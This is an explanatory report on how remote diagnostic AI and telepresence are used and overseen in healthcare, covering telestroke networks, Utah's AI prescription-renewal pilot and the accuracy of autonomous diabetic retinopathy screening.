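# Human oversight of remote diagnostic and telepresence AI in healthcare

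## What are remote diagnostic AI and telepresence, and who can oversee them?

Remote diagnostic AI is software that suggests or issues a diagnosis, risk estimate or referral for a patient who has no specialist on site. Telepresence is a live audio and video link, sometimes with a steerable robot or instrument at the patient's end, through which a distant clinician examines the patient. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people check, correct, override or stop a system. Overseeing remote diagnosis is difficult largely because the patient's clinic lacks the specialists best able to do it.

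Low-income countries have about 1.3 radiologists per million people (910 for 702 million), compared with 85.3 per million in high-income countries, according to International Atomic Energy Agency data that Humphreys (2025) reported in *Leveraging teleradiology with artificial intelligence*. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* cites an earlier estimate of 3.7 eye specialists per million people in low-income countries and 76.2 in high-income ones. Training more doctors would help, but Global Burden of Disease researchers estimate that the world needs 7.1 million more just to reach a moderate level of health coverage, as ICT&health reported in *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026).

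### The chain of care

In a hypothetical case, a woman with diabetes visits a village clinic because her sight has blurred. The nurse photographs the back of each eye with a retinal camera. A model scores the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The clinic sends the images and score over a mobile network to an eye specialist four hours' drive away, who agrees with the score and refers the woman to a hospital for treatment.

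Real services look much like this. *Investigation into Application of AI and Telemedicine in Rural Communities* (Perez, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a project in Nepal in which health workers without specialist training run eye and ear, nose and throat equipment that connects them to a hub of specialists and prediction software. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Advancing Diagnostic Excellence in Rural Areas* (2026), Shawn Vainio, a family doctor in western Alaska, described the system there. About 26,000 people live in more than 50 villages, hundreds of miles from the nearest hospital. Local residents, many with a high-school education, train as community health aides. They work through a structured manual and report their findings to a physician, nurse practitioner or physician associate, who directs the care. Vainio's organisation also uses an AI-supported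 tool to diagnose skin conditions.

Something can go wrong at every step. The patient may come late, or not at all, because she would lose a day's work to the journey. The nurse may take a blurred picture, or the camera may have broken months ago. Caroline Perrin Franck, who directs the Geneva Digital Health Hub and works with a telemedicine network in French-speaking Africa, told Humphreys that the problems start here, with too few technicians to operate the machines and too few staff to maintain them. Rich countries have similar but milder problems. *Artificial intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025) lists outdated hardware, slow broadband and too few IT staff among the obstacles in rural America.

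The model's training images may show different kinds of people from those in the village, or come from different cameras. Salim Azzabi Zouraq, a digital health expert at the World Health Organization, warned in Humphreys's article that an AI trained mainly on one region might work poorly for patients elsewhere. Prashant Warier, whose Mumbai company makes such software, replied that his firm trains on data from several sources and has "not encountered significant problems". Warier has a product to sell and gave no figures, so the concern remains until someone measures the model's accuracy where it is used. Later sections cover two further faults. The model's stated probabilities may not match how common the disease is locally, and the woman may have an eye disease that the training data did not include.

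The network can also fail. Vainio stressed that diagnosis in the villages depends on reliable broadband, and he described a storm whose floods and winds left a village of 587 people without homes. Even when the connection works, there may be nobody available to read the images. In South Africa, an X-ray report can take up to 10 days and most X-rays never get one, according to earlier research cited in *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana*.

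Diagnostic software cannot provide the last steps, referral and treatment. Perrin counts the lack of specialists to receive referrals among the biggest obstacles she sees. In 2022 Warier's team carried a battery-powered X-ray unit to Everest base camp and gave results on the spot, but none of the volunteers needed follow-up, so the demonstration did not test referral or treatment. Lyn Behnke, a nurse practitioner in Michigan, told the National Academies workshop about a farmer with frequent falls and serious heart, lung and kidney disease who got worse and died. He faced obstacles that a more accurate model would not have removed: he lived far from the large hospital, he had little access to cardiologists, he waited on insurance approvals, and no one had a system for managing his tests.

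A good model can do little alone, as an illustrative calculation shows. If each of the eight links (patient, operator, device, model, network, remote clinician, referral, treatment) works 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of patients reach treatment. A perfect model would raise that to about 70%.

### Live, stored, assisted and autonomous

Live telepresence connects a specialist with a patient in real time. In northern Minnesota, when a pregnant woman arrives at a small emergency room with bleeding or dangerously high blood pressure, the local team takes her vital signs, starts fetal monitoring and orders tests. The team then connects by video to an obstetric specialist, who guides the examination, the treatment and any transfer.

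In store-and-forward reading, staff record images or data on site and a distant clinician reads them later, so the patient and clinician don't need a shared appointment. One Cairo company runs a platform that screens scans uploaded by hospitals and matches each one to a radiologist from a worldwide network of 150, based on specialty, availability and urgency. The radiologist can work from another continent at any hour, but cannot direct the patient during the scan or get a second image before the patient leaves.

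AI can sit inside either arrangement, and the question that matters most for safety is who acts on its output. Some software assists a clinician, who makes the decision. With autonomous AI, people act on the output without a clinician first checking that case. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, divides the field more finely in *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy that its editorial panel revised in May 2026. Assistive software supplies relevant data but calculates no score and draws no conclusion. Augmentative software calculates a score or category, such as a risk index, and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Autonomous software interprets, at one of three levels:

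- Level I recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician must accept or reject.
- Level II goes ahead with an action unless a clinician objects in time.
- Level III starts the action itself and continues until a clinician chooses to intervene.

A Level I system is not autonomous if "autonomous" means that no clinician checks the case first. A clinic therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that a product is "autonomous" unless it knows the product's level.

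A nurse with no doctor in the building may treat a risk score as the diagnosis, however the software is officially classified. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should presume the system is automated and oversee it accordingly. That seems right for a village clinic, where nobody on site can offer a second opinion.

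### How many alarms are true

Three measures describe how often a diagnostic system gets it right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. The first two describe the test. The third depends also on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested:

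$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Take an invented test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
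| Missed cases | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| People correctly cleared | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the first, half of the people it flags are ill. In the second, 99 of the 108 patients referred to the distant specialist are healthy, which is a poor use of scarce specialist time. Even a better test can still produce mostly false alarms when few people are ill. Perez and colleagues report that the Nepal project's retinopathy model had a sensitivity of 98.57% and a specificity of 92.97%. If 1,000 people took a test that accurate and 1% of them were ill, it would produce about 10 true alarms and 70 false ones.

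Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms, which go to a specialist who can correct them. In the right-hand column, the 892 people whom the test cleared include one patient it missed, and an overseer who reads only the flagged cases will never see her case.

### Who can step in, and what they can see

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Someone who can watch the system but not intervene does not meet this definition, nor does someone who can switch it off but has no information about its decisions.

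In January 2026, the US state of Utah began letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, a simpler task than diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) combines several forms of oversight and specifies them in unusual detail, though the published text is still labelled a draft.

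Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah starts with **approval of each case**. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. These physicians judged from information the AI had gathered. This is the weakness of remote approval, because a symptom the AI never asked about will not be in the file. The physicians were also Doctronic's own, though the state has since begun an independent review.

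**Live watching with power to stop** lets the overseer see the exchange as it happens. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic described their symptoms by text chat to AMIE, a Google system, before an appointment. A physician followed each chat over a video call with screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The physician was to interrupt if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, the AI caused the patient serious distress, the conversation threatened clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No chat had to be stopped, but zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the researchers excluded mental health complaints. The method took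 a doctor's full attention for every conversation, which a clinic short of doctors cannot spare.

**Review after the event** doesn't make anyone wait. Under the draft agreement, physicians review every decision for Doctronic's next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare, however, describes a plan to check only 10% of cases in this phase. A later reviewer can consider any side effects or complaints reported since the decision, which an approver couldn't, but by then the patient already has the pills.

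After that, physicians conduct **sampling audits**, reviewing 5–10% of renewals each month. These audits can show that a common kind of error is spreading, but they are poor at finding rare errors. If one of a month's 1,000 renewals is dangerous, an auditor who reads a random 10% of them has a 90% chance of missing it. The sample also has to include cases where the system found nothing to act on, because otherwise auditors can't find the patients it missed. Utah partly requires this by making Doctronic report how often physicians agree with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals.

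Unlike these reviewers, the nurse in the village clinic is in the room with the patient, and she may notice that the woman with the reassuring score cannot find the door handle. But she may not be able to act on what she sees. The EDPS warns that organisations wrongly assume operators have the authority to overrule a system. It notes that people hold back when they feel unqualified or fear the consequences of being wrong, and a nurse using a specialist's software has both reasons to do so.

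A checklist from the EDPS (2026) bases the level of oversight a service needs on risk, with formal and fail-safe oversight where people could be seriously harmed and lighter methods elsewhere. This rule is hard to apply to remote diagnosis because missing a blinding disease is a serious harm, yet the strongest forms of oversight take the most specialist time.

The last form is **control over whether the system runs at all**, which usually belongs to a regulator, a health ministry or a hospital's management. In Utah, either the state office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its exemption from the ordinary rules. The officials who hold this power see very little of any single case, since they get monthly counts, agreement rates, complaints and a few redacted excerpts. About three months in, according to the Utah Office of Artificial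 Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received two monthly reports and had not heard of a serious safety incident from the company or the public. Much of its evidence came from the company it was supervising, although an outside team had found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was live, and in April 2026 it called for immediate suspension. The agreement gives the board no power to end the pilot, which continued and was still in its first phase after seven months. Meanwhile, the state office set up a joint working group with the board. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's experiment had grown to include pilots from three more companies.

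## How does telepresence bring a specialist to a distant patient?

Researchers have tested telepresence most thoroughly in stroke. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Thrombolysis, treatment with a clot-dissolving drug, can restore the blood flow, but doctors usually have to give the drug within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. The drug can also kill a patient whose stroke comes from a bleed, so someone has to tell the two kinds of stroke apart quickly, and a small hospital often has no neurologist to do it. In telestroke, a neurologist at a large centre examines the patient over a live link and advises the local team. Janßen, Pardey and colleagues (2024), in *Support by telestroke networks is associated with increased intravenous thrombolysis*, report that 225 German hospitals treat stroke with this support, and that about one in ten German stroke patients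 now receives telemedical care.

### From the door to the drug

The Neurovascular Network of Southwest Bavaria (NEVAS) is a typical service, in which three stroke centres advise smaller hospitals around the clock (Masouris, Kellert and colleagues, 2024, *Telemedical stroke care significantly improves patient outcome in rural areas*). Suppose a man arrives at one of the smaller hospitals with a drooping face and a weak right arm.

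The emergency team first asks when he was last well, because the time limit for the drug starts then. Then they take him to the CT scanner. A plain scan shows any bleeding, and a second scan, after an injection of dye, shows any blockage in a large artery. The hospital shares the scans with the stroke centre and opens a video stream. The neurologist examines the man using the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale, a checklist scored from 0 (no deficit) to 42. She asks him the month and his age, watches his eyes follow a finger, and has him hold up each arm and leg in turn.

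The neurologist can't do this alone. People at the bedside have to point the camera, lift the arm the patient can't raise, prick his skin to test feeling, and repeat the questions he didn't catch. They also measure his blood pressure and blood sugar (low sugar can look like a stroke), weigh him to work out the dose, and find out whether he takes blood thinners. If they get the time of onset wrong, the neurologist may give dangerous advice even if her reasoning is sound.

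The remote specialist weighs the time, the scans and any reasons to avoid the drug, and the local doctor then gives or withholds it. A patient with a clot in a large artery may also need a thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter up to the clot and pulls it out. The smaller hospitals can't do this, so they start the drug and send the patient on by ambulance, which is known as "drip and ship". About nine in ten NEVAS patients stay at their local hospital, where their recovery depends on local nurses and therapists. The stroke centres therefore train the local staff on site four or five times a year, and in Munich twice a year.

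### Compared with a stroke centre

Kepplinger, Barlinn and colleagues (2016), in *Safety and efficacy of thrombolysis in telestroke*, pooled prospective studies that compared remotely guided thrombolysis with thrombolysis at a stroke centre. Among 1,863 patients who received the drug within three hours, the analysis found no significant difference in bleeding into the brain, in deaths or in independence at three months, according to the summary by Shujaat, Almutairi and colleagues (2026) in *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals*. But the bleeding estimate is very imprecise. The relative risk was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 2.80, so the data are about equally compatible with a large fall in serious bleeding and a near-tripling.

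Mohamed, Elsherif and colleagues (2023), in *Is telestroke more effective than conventional treatment for acute ischemic stroke?*, gathered a much larger set of 12,540 patients. Their odds ratios, with 1 meaning no difference between telestroke and in-person care, were:

- 1.06 for living independently at three months (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.29)
- 1.16 for death within three months (0.94 to 1.43)
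- 0.99 for symptomatic bleeding into the brain (0.73 to 1.34)

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that telestroke is safe. That is probably right, but finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a small rise in deaths. If 10% of patients die under in-person care, the confidence interval is consistent with a death rate of about 9.5% to 13.7% under telestroke.

Only two of the studies in this larger set were randomised trials. Twenty were retrospective and ten prospective, and in such studies the kind of care patients get depends on their doctors, the ambulance service and where they live. Ambulance crews often take patients with a suspected large blockage straight to a big centre, which could leave telestroke with easier cases. Stroke severity was similar in the two groups on average, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. The studies also differed in what they tested. Most of the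 papers didn't specify the form of telemedicine, several tested advice by telephone, and one German project, Stroke Angel, tested notifying the hospital that a stroke patient was on the way.

The evidence is more limited for patients who arrive late. In *Intravenous Thrombolysis by Telestroke in the 3- to 4.5-h Time Window*, Simon, Forghani and colleagues (2021) followed patients in an eastern Saxon network who received thrombolysis between three and four and a half hours after stroke onset. Symptomatic bleeding occurred in 4.9% of the telestroke patients and 6.3% of those at the stroke centre, and 9.6% and 8.3%, respectively, died in hospital. The study was observational and covered two years in one network.

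Remote neurologists also seem good at telling a stroke from a seizure, a migraine or another condition that resembles one. *The Advantageous Impact of Telestroke* (Kissi and Annobil, 2025) cites an American programme that made the right diagnosis in 85% of 874 consultations. It also reports a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 82.5%. Together with the paper's predictive values, those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 94%, so the two results can't describe the same cases, though either would be respectable for remote diagnosis.

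### Compared with what a small hospital can do alone

A patient who lives two hours from a stroke centre may not reach it in time, so the realistic alternative to remote specialist support is a local hospital without a neurologist. Janßen and colleagues used insurance claims from Lower Saxony for 2018 to 2021 to compare seven hospitals in a telestroke network with seven matched hospitals outside it. The network hospitals gave the clot-dissolving drug in 9.5% of ischaemic strokes, which are caused by clots, while the other hospitals gave it in none. The hospitals outside the network also transferred 28.9% of their patients to another hospital, compared with 5.9% for those in the network.

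Those differences are large, but they come from only 346 cases with support and 90 without, all from one insurer. The unsupported patients were also older, with a median age of 79 against 75. About 3.3% of patients in both groups died in hospital. In a second comparison, limited to districts without a certified stroke unit, 15.4% died in the unsupported hospitals and 3.5% in the supported ones, but the higher figure comes from about eight deaths. Hospitals that join a network may also have given stroke care higher priority before joining. The finding about the drug is still hard to attribute to these weaknesses, because a hospital with nobody qualified to decide on thrombolysis will rarely give it.

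Lazarus, Permana and colleagues (2020), in *Telestroke strategies to enhance acute stroke management in rural settings*, reviewed 19 studies of rural areas in several countries, with 28,496 patients in total. Four of the studies were randomised. Telestroke patients received the drug about 28 minutes sooner after their symptoms began. Mohamed and colleagues cite research in which each 15-minute delay cut the chance of a good outcome by 10%. With telestroke, the odds of dying in hospital were a third lower and the odds of a good recovery at three months were 29% higher, but Lazarus and colleagues rated the certainty of both those results as very low. They had moderate confidence only in the finding that more patients got treatment within three hours, which rests on 629 people. The comparison groups also varied. Some patients had to travel to the stroke centre for the drug, while others had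 gone there directly.

The data covering the longest period come from NEVAS, where Masouris and colleagues studied 5,379 patients in four of the network's hospitals from 2014 to 2019. Of these, 477 received the drug. Between the first two years and the last two, the share of treated patients who got it within 30 minutes of arrival rose from 10.9% to 26.2%. The share who left hospital able to look after themselves rose from 59.4% to 78.5%, and deaths fell from 13% to 5.1%. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, the improvement in recovery remained, but chance could explain the fall in deaths.

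Stroke care was improving everywhere, so Masouris and colleagues judged the network's effect by comparing the rural hospitals' patients with similar ones treated at the Munich centre. Good outcomes rose from 63.2% to 75.8% in the rural hospitals and from 68% to 72.8% in Munich, which supports the claim that the network helped. But the study had no hospitals outside the network, and it left out everyone whom the rural hospitals had transferred to the Munich centre. If staff got better at spotting and transferring the sickest patients, results for those who stayed would improve even if their care did not. The rural hospitals also hired their own neurologists, and the share of drug decisions made over the link fell from 86% to 72%. Patients who didn't need the drug may have waited slightly longer for a scan, since the share of all stroke patients scanned within 30 minutes fell from 55% to 43%.

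Patients who need a thrombectomy may also wait longer. *In-hospital stroke protocol outcomes before and after the implementation of neurological assessments* compares 1,913 patients seen by neurologists in person with 192 patients seen by video in a later period. The share of patients given thrombolysis rose from 8.6% to 18.2%, but the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy also rose, from 103 to 151 minutes. A before-and-after study can't establish that the video link caused either change.

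### Robots and remote-controlled probes

A telestroke camera often sits on a cart that somebody wheels to the bed, whereas a telepresence robot lets the distant doctor move the camera herself. Doctors drove an early wheeled robot, the RP-7, with a joystick. A later model, the RP-VITA, can drive itself to a chosen bed. *Advances in the Application of AI Robots in Critical Care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which doctors assessed comatose patients through the RP-7. Their scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15, differed from the comparison scores by 0.25 points. But when doctors used the RP-7 for night rounds in intensive care, they and the nurses worked together no better than with an ordinary phone call.

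Ultrasound is harder to do at a distance because the picture depends on exactly how a hand presses and tilts the probe. The specialist can watch the live image and talk a nurse through the movements, or control a robotic arm that holds the probe. Chinese hospitals tried a robotic system, the MGIUS-R3, during the COVID-19 pandemic, in one case between cities 1,479 km apart. Li and colleagues report 93% accuracy for positive findings in a trial of 22 COVID-19 cases. In another study of 32 patients, images of the liver, kidneys and other abdominal organs were good enough for diagnosis. Studies this small can show that the method works, but they provide little evidence of how often it misses something. The system also needs a stable 5G connection for the whole examination, which rules out many of the places that most lack someone to do the scan.

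### What the camera leaves out

A camera and microphone carry only sight and sound. A doctor at the bedside can also press the belly to feel whether it is rigid, bend the neck to check for stiffness, or notice that one foot is colder than the other. She may smell alcohol, an infected wound or the fruity breath of uncontrolled diabetes. A local colleague can check for most of these signs and report them, if the specialist thinks to ask and the colleague knows what a rigid belly feels like.

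Incidental findings are harder to replace because nobody knows to ask about them. A doctor in the room may notice a bruise on the other arm, or the patient's wife shaking her head when he says he takes his tablets, but a specialist on video sees only what someone points the camera at.

In a randomised trial of hospital-level care at home, Shujaat and colleagues report that patients whose doctor visited by video did no worse on safety or satisfaction than patients whose doctor came to the house. About 20% of the video group still needed a doctor in person at some point, which gives a rough idea of how often video isn't enough. Doctors in the trial could make those visits, but a village clinic usually can't send one, so video care might not be as safe there.

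### When AI joins the link

Software can sort scans before a specialist opens them. Suppose a distant radiologist starts a shift with 60 head scans waiting and spends five minutes on each. If she reads them in random order, a patient with a serious finding waits about two and a half hours on average. If software moves 12 suspicious scans to the front, those patients wait less than half an hour on average. Most seriously ill patients then have their scans read sooner, but a patient whose bleed the software missed waits about three hours on average, longer than she would have without the software.

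Software can also guide a nurse through an ultrasound scan, giving directions for moving the probe and saving the clips it scores as good. The specialist may then see only those clips, without knowing what the software left out. The specialist should be able to open the full recording and see which parts of the body the probe missed.

AI can also draft the advice. Hart (2026), in *International Telemedicine Program*, studied a charity through which about 1,350 African clinicians send written case notes to more than 100 volunteer physicians in the United States, who write back. Hart entered the notes from 50 past consultations into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical decisions, and counted what each reply contained.

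| Reply included | OpenEvidence | Volunteer physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses or a working diagnosis | 41 (82%) | 12 (24%) |
| Next steps, such as tests or questions | 50 (100%) | 42 (84%) |
| Immediate treatment | 50 (100%) | 29 (58%) |
| Warning signs | 26 (52%) | 4 (8%) |
| Concerns about management or follow-up | 37 (74%) | 9 (18%) |

In 34 of the 50 cases, the clinician had asked what else might be wrong with the patient. Only 12 of the physicians' replies named any diagnosis, so at least 22 of those clinicians didn't get a direct answer.

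But Hart recorded only whether a reply contained a diagnosis or a treatment, not whether it was correct or whether the patient got better. A long list of diagnoses scores well even if the right one is missing. OpenEvidence recommended immediate treatment every time, including in the nine cases where the clinician had asked only what more to find out before going ahead. Some of those recommendations may have been premature. Hart also left out cases too ambiguous to classify, which are probably among those where an experienced doctor helps most.

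Hart suggests that AI could supply a thorough first draft for a physician to cut down to what the local clinic can do. The study didn't test this approach, though it seems sensible. A physician who starts from a fluent draft may think less about what it leaves out, since people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. And if nobody felt the patient's belly, the notes available to the AI and the physician won't record whether it was rigid.

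### When the link fails

Kissi and Annobil list patchy networks, unreliable internet and expensive data among the main obstacles to telestroke in Africa, especially in rural areas. A service in such places needs a plan for what to do if the connection drops during an examination.

The telephone is a good first fallback for stroke care. Mohamed and colleagues include an English network in which specialists advised by phone. About 46% of its telephone patients were independent at three months, the same share as among patients treated in person. The telephone patients waited longer for the drug, however, at 77 minutes compared with 54. Lazarus and colleagues found no marked difference between video and telephone in the time from first symptoms to treatment.

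A brain scan can't be sent over a phone call, however. If the images can't get through either, someone on site has to be able to rule out a bleed, or the patient has to be transferred to a hospital where someone can. Staff should know in advance how many minutes to spend trying to restore a failed connection before phoning, whom to call, and which patients to put in an ambulance without waiting for advice. A robotic ultrasound arm should stop pressing and lift away from the patient as soon as it loses contact with the operator.

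If the connection fails, the clinic loses any AI software that runs on a distant server along with the specialist, but software on the clinic's own computer will keep producing advice. If the nurse follows that advice, the software becomes autonomous in practice. The fallback plan should therefore state whether she may act on the software's advice alone, and for which patients.

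## How well does autonomous screening work where there is no specialist?

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is the longest-established use of autonomous diagnostic AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018, based partly on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The disease suits automation because it shows in a photograph of the retina before the patient notices anything wrong, and early treatment prevents much of the blindness. Yet even in the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should.

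### From photograph to referral

In the IDx-DR trial, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. They took two of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. Within seconds, the software checked the focus, colour and exposure, and whether the pictures covered the right area. The operator had up to three attempts to take pictures the software would accept. If all three failed, the operator put in drops to widen the patient's pupils and had three more.

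Once the pictures passed, separate detectors searched for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another model combined their outputs into a yes-or-no result for "more than mild" retinopathy, the stage at which an eye doctor should consider treatment. Patients with a positive result need to see an eye doctor, and those with a negative result should come back in a year. Patients whose pictures never pass also need to see an eye doctor, because their retinas haven't been assessed.

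AEYE-DS, a newer American product, needs an internet connection because it analyses the photographs on a remote server. Researchers in Tanzania chose different software for a trial partly because it works offline, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025).

### How accurate the software is

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites to test IDx-DR, an autonomous screening system for diabetic retinopathy. Certified photographers took wide-angle stereo photographs and a scan of the retina's layers for every patient, and experts at an independent reading centre graded the images. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. After statistical modelling, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and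 its specificity was 90.7%. It missed one of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where experts had graded the same pictures that the software analysed. Sensitivity was lower in the trial, where the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina, in three dimensions, while the software analysed photographs taken by beginners. Human examiners also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye with a lens found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that this kind of expert grading finds.

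IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final, which reduces concern about the company's influence. The choice of patients matters more for a village clinic, because the trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. It therefore offers no direct evidence about the hypothetical woman who came to the nurse because her sight had blurred.

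A larger study in Thailand tested a system built by Google, and Google researchers co-wrote the paper. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, studied 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists read every image as a safety check, so the programme wasn't strictly autonomous. The specialists' sensitivity was lower, at 84.8%, and their specificity was about the same, at 95.5%.

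*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS that used one photograph per eye. AEYE Health, which makes the system, employs several of the authors.

| | Camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) | 60% |
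| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) | 68% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) | 53% |

These are good results, but they come from fewer than 900 patients. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report more than 1,200, but they count the 317 people in AEYE-2 twice, since all of them were also in AEYE-1. Few of the patients had the condition being screened for. The AEYE-1 percentages are consistent with the system finding 53 of 57 cases, and this small number of cases is why the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 83%. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues conclude that their system is more sensitive than IDx-DR, but the confidence intervals overlap and the two systems were tested on different patients.

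The handheld results matter most for remote clinics, where a desktop camera may be too expensive or too hard to move, but they don't apply to every handheld device. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a handheld successor to IDx-DR, tested in a study that its maker funded. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82% for this device.

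Results vary more in independent tests. Ansari and colleagues report that when the US Department of Veterans Affairs ran seven algorithms on more than 311,000 images from nearly 24,000 veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The definition of disease can matter as much as the choice of software. When Dutch researchers tested IDx-DR in a diabetes service, its sensitivity for disease that needs referral was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. Still, a model can work far from where it was trained. Software trained on Singaporean images had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89% among 1,574 patients in Zambia.

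Rudnicka, Owen and colleagues (2025) invited the makers of 25 systems to enter a comparison in England's national screening programme, but only eight systems were tested. Their paper, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, reports high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease. Public and charitable bodies funded the work. The result supports using these systems to decide which images human graders should read, which is less demanding than replacing the graders. It does not show how well the systems that were not tested would perform.

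### Compared with sending the pictures to a person

A clinic with a camera and an internet connection could instead use store-and-forward reading. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening* (Chen, Chan and Chan, 2026) pooled 28 studies of the two approaches. For disease that needs referral, AI had a sensitivity of 96.2%, compared with 88.6% for store-and-forward reading. For sight-threatening disease, the figures were 96.2% and 84.2%.

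Chen and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which puts found cases and false referrals on one scale:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here *N* is the number of people screened and *p*ₜ is the risk of disease at which a referral becomes worthwhile. At a *p*ₜ of 10%, nine false referrals cancel out one found case. If 15% of people have the disease, AI scores 140.7 per 1,000 people screened and store-and-forward reading scores 120.8. A service with very few eye hospital places should set *p*ₜ higher, since each false referral takes up a larger share of them.

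These figures don't show that AI reads better than people do, because the two sets come from different studies, with different patients and cameras. Chen and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that AI is superior. Only six of the 28 studies covered store-and-forward reading. Four of those date from 2002 to 2011, and the paper's table lists automated algorithms as the test in one of them. Judging from this evidence, good software is probably about as accurate as a competent remote grader on photographs that both can read.

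### Photographs the software can't read

Many photographs never get that far. The share that software rejects varies enormously, as these figures from Abràmoff, Dvey-Aharon, Chen and their colleagues show.

| Setting | Software | Drops to widen the pupils | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 trial | AEYE-DS | After three failed attempts | 0.9% |
| US primary care trial | IDx-DR | After three failed attempts | 3.9% |
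| Community screening in India, smartphone camera | Medios | Yes | 7.8% |
| National programme in China | VoxelCloud Retina | No | 14.0% |
| US telemedicine service | IDx-DR | No | 36.5% |

The same product had a rejection rate nine times higher in a working service than in its trial. Much of the gap probably comes from the use of pupil-dilating drops. In the trial, 23.6% of patients needed them before the software could give a result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual rejection rate at 12% to 43% without drops, compared with 3.4% with them. Drops take up to half an hour to work and can trigger an attack of glaucoma in a few people, so many clinics prefer not to use them. Handheld cameras add to the problem. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a fall of about 20% in readable images when field workers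 use these cameras without drops.

How often a system rejects pictures as unreadable also depends on its maker's choices. In a Finnish study that Chen and colleagues include, 21 algorithms assessed pictures of the same 156 patients, and the share they rejected ranged from none to 28.2%. A strict system sends away people whose pictures a specialist could read, while a lenient one may clear people whose pictures are too poor to judge. A buyer who compares only sensitivity and specificity will miss this difference, because most trials calculate both from readable pictures alone.

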